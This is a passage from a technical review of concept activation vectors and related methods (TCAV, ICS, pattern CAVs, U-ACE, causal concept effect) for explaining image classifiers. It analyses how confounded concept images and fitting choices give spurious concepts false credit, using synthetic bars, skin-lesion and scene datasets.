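Goyal and colleagues had reported the opposite for balanced bars, where TCAV scored the importance of colour as zero. A neutral TCAV score is near 0.5, and a score of 0 means that a step towards the concept lowered the output for every image. If they meant a TCAV score of 0, they were therefore wrong to treat the result as neutral. They may instead have meant that colour failed the significance test.

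The two studies used the same kind of images and similar three-layer networks, so their disagreement may come from a different layer, random seed or significance test. An unstable score would also produce such a disagreement. Schrouff and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant concepts flipped between 0 and 1 when they resampled the concept images. One reassuring result on balanced data is therefore weak evidence that TCAV is safe to use on such data.

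### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

To fix this, Schrouff and colleagues combined TCAV with integrated gradients, an older method that adds up the gradient along a path from an uninformative input to the actual one. Their measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), does this in the activations of a layer:

ICS(a, a′) = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt

Here a is the image's activations, v is the CAV, h is the probability of the class, and a′ is a baseline, such as the activations of a black image. The bracket measures how far the image lies from the baseline along the CAV. The integral is the average slope of the output in the CAV's direction between the baseline and the image. Their product estimates how much of the change in output comes from the concept. The score for a whole class is the average ICS over its images, not the share of images with a positive ICS.

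The path matters because a derivative at a single point doesn't show how much the probability changes. The same derivative might accompany a rise from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

Two special cases don't need the integral. If the baseline is the image's own activations moved back a distance λ along the CAV, a′ = a − λv, then ICS is simply h(a) − h(a′), the drop in output caused by that move. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline where the output is 0.5, it becomes

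ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where p is the output for the image and θ is the angle between the CAV and the classifier's weights.

On balanced BARS, ICS scored colour close to zero and orientation about +0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones, as its inventors had hoped. To evaluate the class-wide scores, Schrouff and colleagues trained a second network to recognise colour instead of orientation. They took each concept's score in the network trained to recognise it and subtracted its score in the other network. A faithful TCAV score should give a difference of 0.5, since a concept should score 1 when it affects the classification and 0.5 when it doesn't.

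The median contrast for TCAV was far from 0.5 in all six combinations of two concepts and three layers. It was 0 in three, 0.93 in one and 1 in two, and in five of the six the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1. For ICS with a black image as baseline, the medians lay between 0.33 and 0.56, and no interval was wider than 0.18.

The comparison was repeated on BAM, a dataset made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Its ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene are combined so that neither predicts the other. One network was trained to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the median TCAV contrast was 0.06 or less for four of the six concepts tested and 1 for the other two. The ICS contrasts were all between 0.73 and 0.92.

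The size of an ICS score is harder to interpret because it depends on the baseline. For the concept "dog" in that same layer, the contrast was 0.75 when the baseline was a step back along the CAV, 0.17 with a black image, and 0.05 with a baseline chosen to make the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. The 0.75 also depends on the step size, which was λ = 100. Smaller steps shrink every score, and very large steps make every direction look relevant. Schrouff and colleagues left the choice of λ to future work. Earlier layers gave poor results even with the most favourable baseline, and the contrast for "dog" fell to zero in one of them.

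The likely reason is that early layers have so many units that a few concept images aren't enough to estimate a direction accurately. On BARS, cutting the number of concept images per unit from 30 to 0.1 reduced the ICS contrast from 45% to 15%. A low ICS score can therefore result from a badly estimated CAV even when the classifier uses the concept.

Moving activations along a CAV also cannot substitute for editing the image. Schrouff and colleagues moved activations across a linear classifier's boundary between a concept's presence and absence, then searched for an image that would produce the new activations. They could find images that looked identical to the original, even though the linear classifier now gave the opposite answer about the concept. The network's prediction did not change. They warn that removing a concept from the activations is not the same as measuring its causal effect.

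BARS and BAM were both balanced in these tests, so the results show that ICS deals with sign counting but not whether it deals with confounding. The cos²θ formula suggests that it doesn't. In the two-unit network at r = 0.8, a mean-difference CAV gives cos²θ = 0.39, so a bar that the network classifies as horizontal with high confidence gets an ICS of about 0.20 for colour. The CAV for orientation tilts towards colour by the same amount, and its ICS is about 0.30. Colour, which the network ignores, would get almost two-thirds as much credit as orientation, the only feature it uses. A least-squares CAV does far better, giving 0.01 for colour and 0.49 for orientation. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that confounding can make CAVs unreliable whichever score is computed from them.

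Schrouff and colleagues' results on ordinary photographs are harder to judge because nobody knows which concepts the network uses. For the class "basketball" in ImageNet, TCAV gave scores of 0.85 for the players' perceived gender and 0.91 for their perceived race, compared with 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey. ICS ranked the ball first and scored gender and race no higher than CAVs fitted to shuffled labels. This agrees with the results on BARS, where TCAV gave significant scores to a concept that the classifier ignored. However, Schrouff and colleagues checked the network on only a few hand-picked pictures and say that their result does not prove that the network is unbiased.

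They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People with no explanation were right 69% of the time, those with class-wide scores 65%, and those with both class-wide scores and the ICS scores for each picture 82%. This was a hard test for class-wide scores because it was about single pictures, many of them odd cases.

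### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues studied how CAVs change as two concepts become more closely linked. They built Elements, a dataset of synthetic images that each contain four small shapes. In the simple version, the shapes come in three colours, four outlines and three textures. Each combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", is a class, and an image can belong to several classes.

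They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of properties was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be blue or green. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two CAVs. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version, slightly positive in the second, and close to the similarity between two CAVs for the same concept in the third. Triangle images also began to score higher than random images on the "red" CAV, an effect called entanglement.

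In the first version, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores for "striped triangles" across several layers, which is correct because nothing else defines the class. In the second version, red also scored highly. Yet the network recognised the class in all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network is unlikely to be using red and that the entangled CAVs explain its high score.

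Perfect accuracy does not fully support that conclusion. In the second version every red shape is a triangle, so a network could let redness raise the "triangle" score without ever making a mistake. Striped red squares would reveal this, but the dataset has none. The result does show that the network recognises striped triangles that aren't red. Recolouring, which gave a direct answer on BARS, could test whether redness adds anything to the score of those that are.

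### A melanoma classifier

The same problem arises in medical images, where it is less clear-cut. Following earlier work by Yan and colleagues, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs. They fitted CAVs for 12 features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, and for three possible spurious concepts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

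The linear classifiers for the medical features were right only 50–65% of the time when random photographs served as the images without the concept, and guessing gives 50%. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to images that dermatologists had labelled as lacking the feature altogether. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the switch also changed what the vectors meant. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their CAVs should be dissimilar, but "irregular" was the only concept with a positive similarity to "regular", at 0.11. Other opposed pairs were also often each other's closest match.

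This probably happened because both CAVs in a pair used the same images for "absent". A vector fitted to separate regular structures from no structures can do so by detecting structures of any kind, and so can the vector for irregular structures. The pattern disappeared when random photographs served as the comparison.

Without that check, the TCAV scores would have looked convincing. They agreed across many layers, and irregular features scored highly for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The less accurate CAVs gave similar scores. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. The CAVs for the spurious concepts were more accurate, at 80–90%, but the scores for rulers suggested a positive influence on melanoma at one layer and a negative influence at another.

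### The concept images or the network?

In the melanoma case, the similarities changed when the comparison images changed, even though the network stayed the same, so the concept images are at least partly responsible. Other work, such as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, attributes entangled CAVs to correlations in the training data. The difference matters because someone auditing a finished classifier can choose new concept images but usually can't retrain the network.

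Results on Elements cannot resolve this question, because the dataset's concept images came from the same altered data as its training images. A concept image for "red" contains four red shapes of whatever kinds the dataset allows, which in the second version means four red triangles. In the third version, the concept images for "red" and "triangle" are of the same kind, so their CAVs would be almost identical in any network, including an untrained one.

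The same doubt applies to Nicolson and colleagues' suggestion that the network represents colours such as red and blue as mutually exclusive. They noticed that the CAVs for these colours have negative similarities, but the concept images could produce this pattern by themselves. An image with four red shapes contains no blue or green, while a random image usually contains some. If every colour had its own perpendicular direction of equal length, mean-difference CAVs for K equally common colours would have a similarity of −1/(K − 1) to one another, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The negative similarities were indeed weaker in the larger version of Elements, which has six colours.

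A two-by-two experiment would separate the effect of the training data from that of the concept images. It would train one network on balanced data and one on confounded data, then compute two sets of CAVs for each network, one from balanced concept images and one from confounded ones. Recolouring would confirm that both networks ignore the concept, so any credit it receives must be false.

The two-unit network gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that confounded training makes the colour unit respond to orientation as well, so that a₂ = C + mY + noise, with m = 0.5. The score still depends only on a₁, so this network ignores colour too. Keeping s₁ = s₂ = 0.1 and working out the CAVs as before gives these derivatives for colour:

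| Training data | Concept images | Mean difference | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (m = 0) | Balanced (r = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced (m = 0) | Confounded (r = 0.8) | 0.62k | 0.17k |
| Confounded (m = 0.5) | Balanced (r = 0) | 0 | −0.41k |
| Confounded (m = 0.5) | Confounded (r = 0.8) | 0.50k | −0.20k |

When the concept vector is a difference of means, it gives a concept false credit only if the concept images are confounded with the class. If the images are balanced, the difference between the red and green averages is exactly the shift that recolouring produces, and that shift does not change the score.

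Least squares can produce a misleading CAV even with balanced images. The regression has to subtract orientation to recover colour from a unit that responds to both, so the CAV points partly away from "horizontal". The TCAV score is then 0, and red looks like evidence against the class. When both the training data and the concept images are confounded, the two errors shift the score in opposite directions. The value of m is invented, and a negative value would reverse its effect. Still, the table suggests that the result depends on how the CAV is fitted, so the experiment should include both fitting methods.

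No published study appears to have run all four combinations. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) come closest in *ICON decomposition*. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into skin photographs from ISIC 2019 and controlled how often it appeared with melanoma. They trained one network on images without the lens, then examined it with nine sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94.

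The score from a linear probe rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total importance shared among 18 concepts and classes. The scores from two kinds of CAV fluctuated but stayed high throughout. The network was the same each time, so only the images can explain the changes. A network can react to an object it has never seen, so Rane and colleagues' assumption that the correct score was zero is less certain.

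In a related test, they used a network that had learned to rely on the lens, and they introduced a timestamp that no training image contained. They then made the timestamp appear with the lens more and more often. One kind of CAV gave the timestamp about 9% of the total importance throughout. The other gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the set of images. Some of the credit for a concept that the network uses can therefore go to one that merely appears beside it in the concept images.

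Rane and colleagues also varied the training data, training ten networks with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma images. They examined all ten with the same set of images, which was mildly confounded because the lens appeared only with melanoma. The networks also relied more on the lens as its share grew, so some of the credit was deserved. The missing test would use balanced concept images to examine a network that ignores the concept despite being trained on confounded data.

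Elements is poorly suited to looking for it, because balanced images for "red" would need to include red squares and circles. The second and third networks were never trained on these, so their activations on such images might mean little. The 90/10 version of BARS is better suited. Its network was trained on every combination of colour and orientation, and recolouring has already shown that it ignores colour.

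## Choosing concept images and correcting the concept direction

If most of the red bars in a set of concept images are horizontal, a vector fitted to "red" will also point towards "horizontal". Researchers have proposed ways to address this when choosing the images, fitting the vector, separating it from other vectors, and checking it. They have rarely tested these fixes on a classifier known to ignore the concept, which would show whether a method wrongly credits the concept with influencing the classifier's output.

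### Images from one class, or balanced across classes

There are two simple ways to break the link between concept and class. One is to balance the concept images, so that red is as common among vertical bars as among horizontal ones. The other is to use images from a single class, such as red and green horizontal bars. Either choice removes the difference in orientation between red and green bars. In the two-unit network, where the score depends only on the orientation unit, the mean-difference vector then no longer makes colour appear to affect the score.

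The two choices give different results when the vector comes from a regression and training has made the colour unit also respond to orientation. On balanced images, least squares subtracts orientation, and this subtraction made red look like evidence against "horizontal" in the earlier example. If every bar is horizontal, orientation doesn't vary, so least squares has nothing to subtract and the derivative is zero.

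*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking all the images from one class, provided that those with the concept and those without it are both representative of that class. Photographs may not meet this condition. For example, if doctors tend to put a ruler beside large melanomas, a ruler vector fitted only to melanomas would still include size, which the classifier may have good reason to use.

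Strong confounding also leaves few images to choose from. The study's symmetric datasets have 400 training images per class, and the concept appears in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. The first class therefore has only eight images without the concept, and the second has only eight with it.

Eight images can still be enough to remove most of the bias. Suppose a set of 800 bars includes eight green horizontal ones, and each unit of the two-unit network has a noise variance of 0.1. A mean-difference vector fitted to all 800 bars would lie 44° from the colour axis, always on the "horizontal" side. A vector fitted to the horizontal bars alone would typically be about 3° off the axis, and equally likely to lean either way. Averaging the red-green differences from both classes would reduce the typical error to about 2°.

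Even an error this small can produce a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Refitting the vector with new red bars won't reveal the error if every fit uses the same eight green bars. The vector is even harder to estimate in layers with many units. If the network had another 510 units that carried only noise, the single-class vector would be about 52° off the colour axis, although most of that error would be in directions that don't affect the score.

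When a cell such as "green horizontal" is empty, one other class that contains images both with and without the concept is enough to fit the concept vector. In the study's asymmetric datasets, one class has 200 training images with the concept and 200 without it, while the other has only eight with it. A vector fitted within the first class can be used for both classes without images from the rare cell, as long as the network represents the concept the same way in both.

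If no class contains both kinds, the images have to come from somewhere else, such as the search engine that Kim and colleagues used. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations of the same network can change drastically with the dataset behind them. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) followed up this finding in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. They ranked 730 concepts by their importance to a scene classifier, once with photographs from ADE20K and once with photographs from PASCAL.

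With TCAV, the concepts that mattered moved between the two lists by an average of 41% of the list's length. A concept ranked first in one list and placed at random in the other would move by 50% on average. A reference method that used human labels and no concept vectors also gave a shift of 41%. Better vectors alone would therefore not solve the problem, because the mix of objects in the photographs also affects the ranking. Nobody knows which of the 730 concepts the classifier ignores, so the comparison can't show which list is more accurate.

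Editing images is another way to fill an empty cell, for example by recolouring red horizontal bars. But anyone who has both the original and edited images can run the classifier on each and directly measure how much it relies on the concept. They would need the concept vector only for another purpose, such as correcting the network.

All of these options except editing require someone to label the concept in each image. The reproducibility study tried to automate this with SpRAy, a program that groups images by heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision. SpRAy worked poorly for complex concepts and very small groups. It is also poorly suited to investigating false credit, because a classifier that ignores a concept may produce similar heatmaps whether or not the concept is present.

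### What a tilted vector does to a correction

The study mainly aimed to compare five methods for repairing biased classifiers, two of which use a concept vector. P-ClArC removes the vector's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network to respond less to that direction.

Such a repair can introduce a fault if the vector is tilted. In the two-unit network, suppose the correlation between colour and orientation is 0.8 and someone removes a mean-difference vector fitted to all the images. The gradient of the score changes from (k, 0) to (0.61k, −0.49k). The score did not depend on colour before the repair, but now red lowers the score for "horizontal". Removing a vector fitted within one class leaves the gradient unchanged.

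The five methods also differ in the images they need. The two vector methods need one class that includes images both with and without the concept. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko proposed, and Group DRO need examples of all four combinations of class and concept. Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with high error.

The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), can work with empty cells. It edits each image until the classifier changes its decision, then asks a person or an unbiased model whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. However, the study's classifiers were all biased to begin with, so the results don't show what these methods would do to a classifier that already ignores the concept.

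### A linear classifier or a difference of means

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue against the usual practice of fitting the concept vector with a linear classifier, because the direction that best separates two groups of images often differs from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. A linear classifier predicts the concept label from all the units together, so it gives weight to any unit that helps cancel noise in the others.

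Their alternative, the pattern CAV, reverses the regression and predicts each unit's activation from the concept label t:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern CAV is the mean-difference vector. It has no settings to tune and handles differences in scale better than logistic regression. If a unit's activations become ten times larger, its entry in the pattern CAV also becomes ten times larger, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks to a tenth.

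Noise that several units share can distort a linear classifier's concept direction even when all the images come from one class. Suppose every bar in the two-unit example is horizontal, and variations in lighting add the same random amount to both units, with a variance of 0.1. Least squares uses the orientation unit to cancel the lighting in the colour unit, which gives the direction (−0.1, 0.2). The derivative along this direction is −0.45k, so red appears to count against "horizontal". The pattern CAV still points along the colour unit and gives a derivative of zero.

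Pahde and colleagues ran a similar test on a classifier known to ignore the concept. They generated two-dimensional data and used a linear classifier whose weights were perpendicular to the concept's direction, then fitted concept vectors within one class while rotating the direction of the noise. The derivative along the pattern CAV was zero at every angle, but the derivative along the vector from a standard linear classifier changed with the angle. This is good evidence for combining pattern CAVs with single-class images, though only in a very simple setting where nothing else was linked to the concept.

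The pattern CAV is a poor choice when the images are confounded, because it includes the full correlation between class and concept. The proof that noise cancels out assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label, but in confounded images the class is not independent of that label. In the two-unit network, the mean difference tilted much further towards orientation than least squares did. Using balanced images, or images from only one class, avoids this problem.

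More concept images don't help pattern CAVs, because averaging gives rare counterexamples little influence. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) gives the example of a spurious feature that appears in 99 of 100 concept images, where the one image without it barely changes the average. A linear classifier can move its boundary to accommodate that image. In the paper's experiments, linear classifiers became more accurate with more images, while pattern CAVs did not.

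Pahde and colleagues also tested real networks on images to which they had added artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on skin photographs. They measured the true concept direction by subtracting an image's activations without the concept from its activations with it. In every convolutional layer of a VGG16, an older image network, the pattern CAV was closer to this direction than the linear classifier's vector was. The linear classifiers were better at detecting the concept.

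Their test of TCAV scores used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single body part. A network has to use that part, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern CAVs gave the greatest possible distance in all three networks tested, while linear classifiers did so in only one. However, this test can't detect false credit, because only the distance from 0.5 counts. A vector that leaned towards the class would do well, and so would one that pointed the wrong way.

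Pattern CAVs also worked better in RR-ClArC, the method that retrains a network to respond less to a concept. In a VGG16 that relied on the timestamp, the share of relevance on the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with a pattern CAV, but only to 0.55 with the usual linear classifier. In a ResNet-18, the pattern CAV raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73 when every image had a timestamp, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.76 on images without one. Accuracy may have dropped because the CAV included some features of melanoma.

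### Pushing concept vectors apart

Instead of changing the images, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adjusts the vectors. It starts with pattern CAVs for many concepts and changes them together to minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept's vector, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarities between them. I is the identity matrix, so the second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. The first term keeps each vector close to its pattern CAV, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If α is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts. A second weight, β, strengthens the penalty on chosen pairs when it is above 1 and weakens it when it is below 1.

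The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes, and two networks trained to recognise blond hair. The original vectors for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth were very similar. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were almost perpendicular, yet they still separated images with each concept from images without it nearly as well as before. When used to edit pictures, the original "necktie" vector could add a moustache as well as a tie, whereas the adjusted vector added only the tie.

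Good separation is weak evidence that a vector has the right direction, because a vector that partly detects a linked concept can also separate the images. Nobody knows which of the 40 attributes the blond-hair networks use, so the test can't show whether the adjustment removes false credit. The paper's experiments on removing shortcuts don't show this either, because they start with a classifier that has a shortcut.

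The penalty acts only on the vectors in the list, so the list has to include the class as well as the concepts. For the bars, a list with only "red" and "thick" would not correct the tilt of "red" towards "horizontal". Including the class is easy on CelebA because blond hair is one of the attributes.

Even then, the result depends on whether one vector is turned or both. In the two-unit network with a correlation of 0.8, the mean-difference vectors for "red" and "horizontal" are only about 13° apart. Turning both away from each other by the same amount until they are perpendicular puts each on its own axis. But if "horizontal" stays fixed and only "red" moves, the derivative for red changes from 0.62k to −0.62k, so the error is the same size with the opposite sign.

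The penalty can also introduce an error when two concepts really share part of their representation. In one version of the network, the colour unit also responds to orientation, with a strength of 0.5. The changes caused by recolouring and by rotating a bar are then 63° apart, and mean differences from balanced images recover both correctly. Turning the two vectors equally until they are perpendicular changes the derivative for red from its correct value of zero to −0.23k.

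Some concepts are also linked in reality. Smiling raises the cheeks, so removing everything related to high cheekbones from a "smiling" vector leaves it representing a smile that real faces rarely show. A low β can exempt such pairs from the correction, but someone has to choose them.

### Checking what the vector responds to

Researchers usually check a concept vector by measuring how accurately it separates new images with the concept from new images without it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this check on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 148 kinds of object. For each kind, such as horses, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 other images without horses that the classifier wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second classifier to separate these from ordinary images without horses.

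The second classifier's training images showed no horses, yet on average such classifiers recognised the target object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two vectors for each object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from spurious features, such as the pasture around a horse.

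The experiment probably overstates this, because the first classifier chose the second one's training images. Even if the first classifier's vector represented horses perfectly and its mistakes were due only to random noise, the images it mislabelled would have unusually high values along that vector. A second classifier trained on them would learn a similar vector and so recognise horses without using any spurious feature.

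Their other measurements give more direct evidence. The first is accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random one, which they call hard accuracy. The second, the segmentation score, is the share of the vector's positive response that falls on the object. The third is robustness to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image, adding noise, removing colour or replacing the background:

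R = 1 − average of |v · Δa| / ‖Δa‖

Here Δa is the resulting change in the activations, and v has length 1. A score of 1 means the change does not affect the projection of the activations onto v.

The table also includes segmentation CAVs, which are fitted so that their response matches the object's outline, and pooled vectors, which give each channel (a feature that the layer computes at every position) a single weight for the whole image.

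| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern CAV | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation CAV | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Linear classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation CAV, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The linear classifiers and pattern CAVs lost most of their advantage over guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.5, when the background changed. Some of the loss may have occurred because the edited pictures look unnatural. The segmentation CAVs lost much less, but they need an outline of every object and cannot represent a concept without a location, such as an overall colour cast.

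The other two scores, segmentation and robustness, need a baseline. A response spread evenly over the image would have a segmentation score equal to the share of the image that the object fills. A vector that represents nothing can still have high robustness. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, roughly the size of the layer tested, a random direction would score about 0.997, higher than any vector in the table.

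These measurements test the vectors, not the explanations based on them, and nobody knows which of the 148 objects matter to each of the network's classes. They also deal with backgrounds rather than class labels. A closer equivalent for the bars would be to check whether the "red" vector also separates horizontal from vertical bars of the same colour. In the two-unit network with a correlation of 0.8, the reading along the mean-difference vector is 1.56 higher for red bars than for green ones of the same orientation, but also 1.25 higher for horizontal bars than for vertical ones of the same colour. Even a correct vector may show such a gap if the network itself mixes the two concepts, so the gap is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of a bad vector.

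### Taking uncertainty into account

Piratla and colleagues designed their method, U-ACE, to give less credit to concepts that it cannot read reliably from the network. It scores each concept with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so it needs no labeled concept images. It then checks how well a linear function of the network's activations can reproduce each concept's CLIP scores, and treats a poor match as high uncertainty.

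Finally, U-ACE predicts the class score f(x) from all the concept scores together. Its weights w minimise

β Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − Σₖ wₖmₖ(xᵢ)]² + (1/λ) Σₖ εₖ²wₖ²

The first sum runs over images and the others over concepts. mₖ is the score for concept k, εₖ is its average uncertainty, and β and λ, which are fitted to the data, balance the two terms. The more uncertain a concept is, the more strongly the second term shrinks that concept's weight towards zero.

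When Piratla and colleagues switched between ADE20K and PASCAL, the concepts in U-ACE's ranking moved by 19% of the list, compared with 41% for TCAV. U-ACE pulls the scores of uncertain concepts towards zero, which makes its rankings more stable whether or not they are correct.

Fitting all the concepts at once adjusts for the correlations between them, much like the backdoor adjustment, but the penalty can partly undo this. Suppose a score depends only on orientation, and colour has a correlation of 0.8 with orientation. With a penalty of 0.01 on both concepts, orientation gets a weight of 0.97 and colour 0.02. If orientation is harder to detect and its penalty rises to 0.2, while colour's stays at 0.01, the weights become 0.65 and 0.28. A spurious concept that is easy to detect, such as a printed tag, could similarly be given weight that belongs to class features that are harder to detect.

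On ImageNet, U-ACE searched 2,020 concepts for incidental features that earlier researchers had linked to particular classes, such as a door for "doormat". It placed the known feature among the top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 classes, while two competing methods did so for 31 and 29. These counts don't measure how many of the listed concepts are wrong, and Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence on this.

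A controlled test of U-ACE used pictures of cars and planes with a letter, U or Z, in the corner. It compared three small networks: one trained on images where every car had a U and every plane a Z, one where the letters were random, and one where every car had a Z and every plane a U. As expected, the importance of U for "car" fell from the first network to the third, both with U-ACE and with the methods it was compared to.

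The letters did not help the network trained with random letters predict the class, so it comes closest to a classifier known to ignore the concept. However, Piratla and colleagues explained each network with new images that had the same pattern of letters as its training data, so the images for this network also had random letters and no confounding that could distort the explanation. A harder test would explain the same network with images in which every car has a U, and check whether the explanation still assigns the letter no importance.

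## Measuring the effect in photographs

Taking a car out of a street photograph is harder than redrawing a bar in another colour. One solution is to build the photographs from parts. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, did this for BAM, the dataset that Schrouff and colleagues used to test TCAV. They pasted objects from COCO onto scenes from Miniplaces, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. Each scene is also available without the object, so every image has a counterfactual pair.

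### An object in the bathroom

Goyal and colleagues used the same construction, known as COCO-Miniplaces, to measure CaCE in photographs. The class label is the scene, "bathroom" or "shower", and the concept is the presence of a pasted object. They pasted the same object at the same size and in the same place every time. They varied how often it appeared in each class, trained a ResNet-50 on each version, and compared each network's output for "bathroom" with and without the object.

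They published results in 2019 and again in a 2020 revision.

| Object's share of bathrooms / showers | True CaCE, 2020 | True CaCE, 2019 | ConExp, 2019 | TCAV score, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.750 |
| 95/5 | 0.604 | 0.489 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.611 | 0.741 | 1.000 |
| 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

In the 2020 revision, ConExp at 60/40 was 0.23 and the TCAV score was 0.723.

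ConExp overestimates the effect in every row, but by much less than on BARS. At 99/1, its error is 0.13 here and 0.42 on BARS. The difference follows from the formula for ConExp's error, in which the error grows with the classifier's reliance on the feature that defines the class. Bathrooms and showers look alike, so the network relies little on the scene itself. TCAV gives the same score of 1.000 to effects of 0.226 and 0.611.

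Pasting an object also hides part of the scene. Yang and Kim trained a scene classifier on images with pasted objects and then removed the objects. Its confidence rose for 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly and stayed roughly the same for the rest. Objects don't predict scenes in BAM, so the rise probably comes from uncovering the background. This effect should partly cancel out in the bathroom test, because hiding part of a bathroom lowers the output for "bathroom", hiding part of a shower raises it, and CaCE averages over both. Pasting a plain grey patch of the same shape would show how much of the effect remains.

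### Why the same link can have no effect

Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they were the most confusing pair in the dataset. Randomly chosen pairs were often so distinct that the classifier learned to ignore the object, and the true effect was always zero.

A calculation for an ideal classifier shows why. At 99/1, seeing the object multiplies the odds of "bathroom" by 99, and not seeing it divides them by 99. If the rest of the picture favours "bathroom" by only 2 to 1, the probability of "bathroom" is 0.995 with the object and 0.02 without it, an effect of about 0.975. If the alternative is a forest, the rest of the picture might favour "bathroom" by a million to one. Without the object, the odds are still about 10,000 to 1, so removing it lowers the probability by only 0.0001. The object and the class are just as strongly linked as before, but the rest of the picture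 is enough to identify the bathroom without the object.

Clear class features make a spurious concept less useful, but a trained network may still rely on it. Orientation is perfectly visible in BARS, so an ideal classifier would ignore colour, yet the network trained at 99/1 had a colour effect of 0.585.

By the same reasoning, the object at 60/40 changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which can move an ideal classifier's output by at most 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. Both measured effects are smaller than that. An effect of 0.13 may therefore be a sensible use of the training data, although it would still cause mistakes wherever the object and the scene are not linked.

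Finding no effect for one pair of classes in an audit does not rule out an effect for another pair, even with the same object and the same degree of confounding. The best pairs to test are those the classifier most often confuses.

### Comparing the 2019 and 2020 results

The effects in all four rows are larger in the 2020 revision than in the 2019 version. Both versions used a ResNet-50, but the pretraining differed. In 2019, the network had already learned to classify all 100 Miniplaces scenes before Goyal and colleagues trained it on bathrooms and showers. This may have given it better scene features and made it rely less on the object.

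The 60/40 figures are a reason for caution about the rise in CaCE from 0.077 in 2019 to 0.13 in 2020. If the test images had the same object shares as the training images, the ConExp formula implies that the scene moved the output by about 0.37 in 2019 and 0.50 in 2020. The later network thus seems to have responded more to both the scene and the object. The object's share of the combined response rose from about 17% to 21%, which is proportionally a much smaller increase than the rise in CaCE.

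Longer training can make a network's probabilities more extreme, which increases its CaCE for every concept it uses. Two networks trained in the same way can also differ by chance, and one CaCE value per setting does not show by how much. A fair test of pretraining would require training several networks from each starting point, with the same images and training schedule.

### Drawing the missing photograph

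Most photographs do not come in parts. For these, Goyal and colleagues propose training a generator, a network that produces images, and asking it for versions with and without the concept. They use a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image I into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder redraws the image from z. Both also receive the class label l and the concept label c. Training a standard conditional VAE minimises

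−E[log p(I | z, c, l)] + KL(q(z | I, c, l) ‖ p(z))

The first term penalises poor redrawings. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution q for z differs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, p(z). Storing information in z therefore tends to increase the penalty, whereas the decoder receives c and l without any penalty. Ideally, z ends up holding everything about the image, such as position and lighting, except the class and the concept.

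There are two ways to estimate CaCE with a trained VAE. The decoder-only estimate uses no real photographs:

1. Draw z at random and choose a class label.
2. Have the decoder draw one image with the concept and one without it, using the same z and class label.
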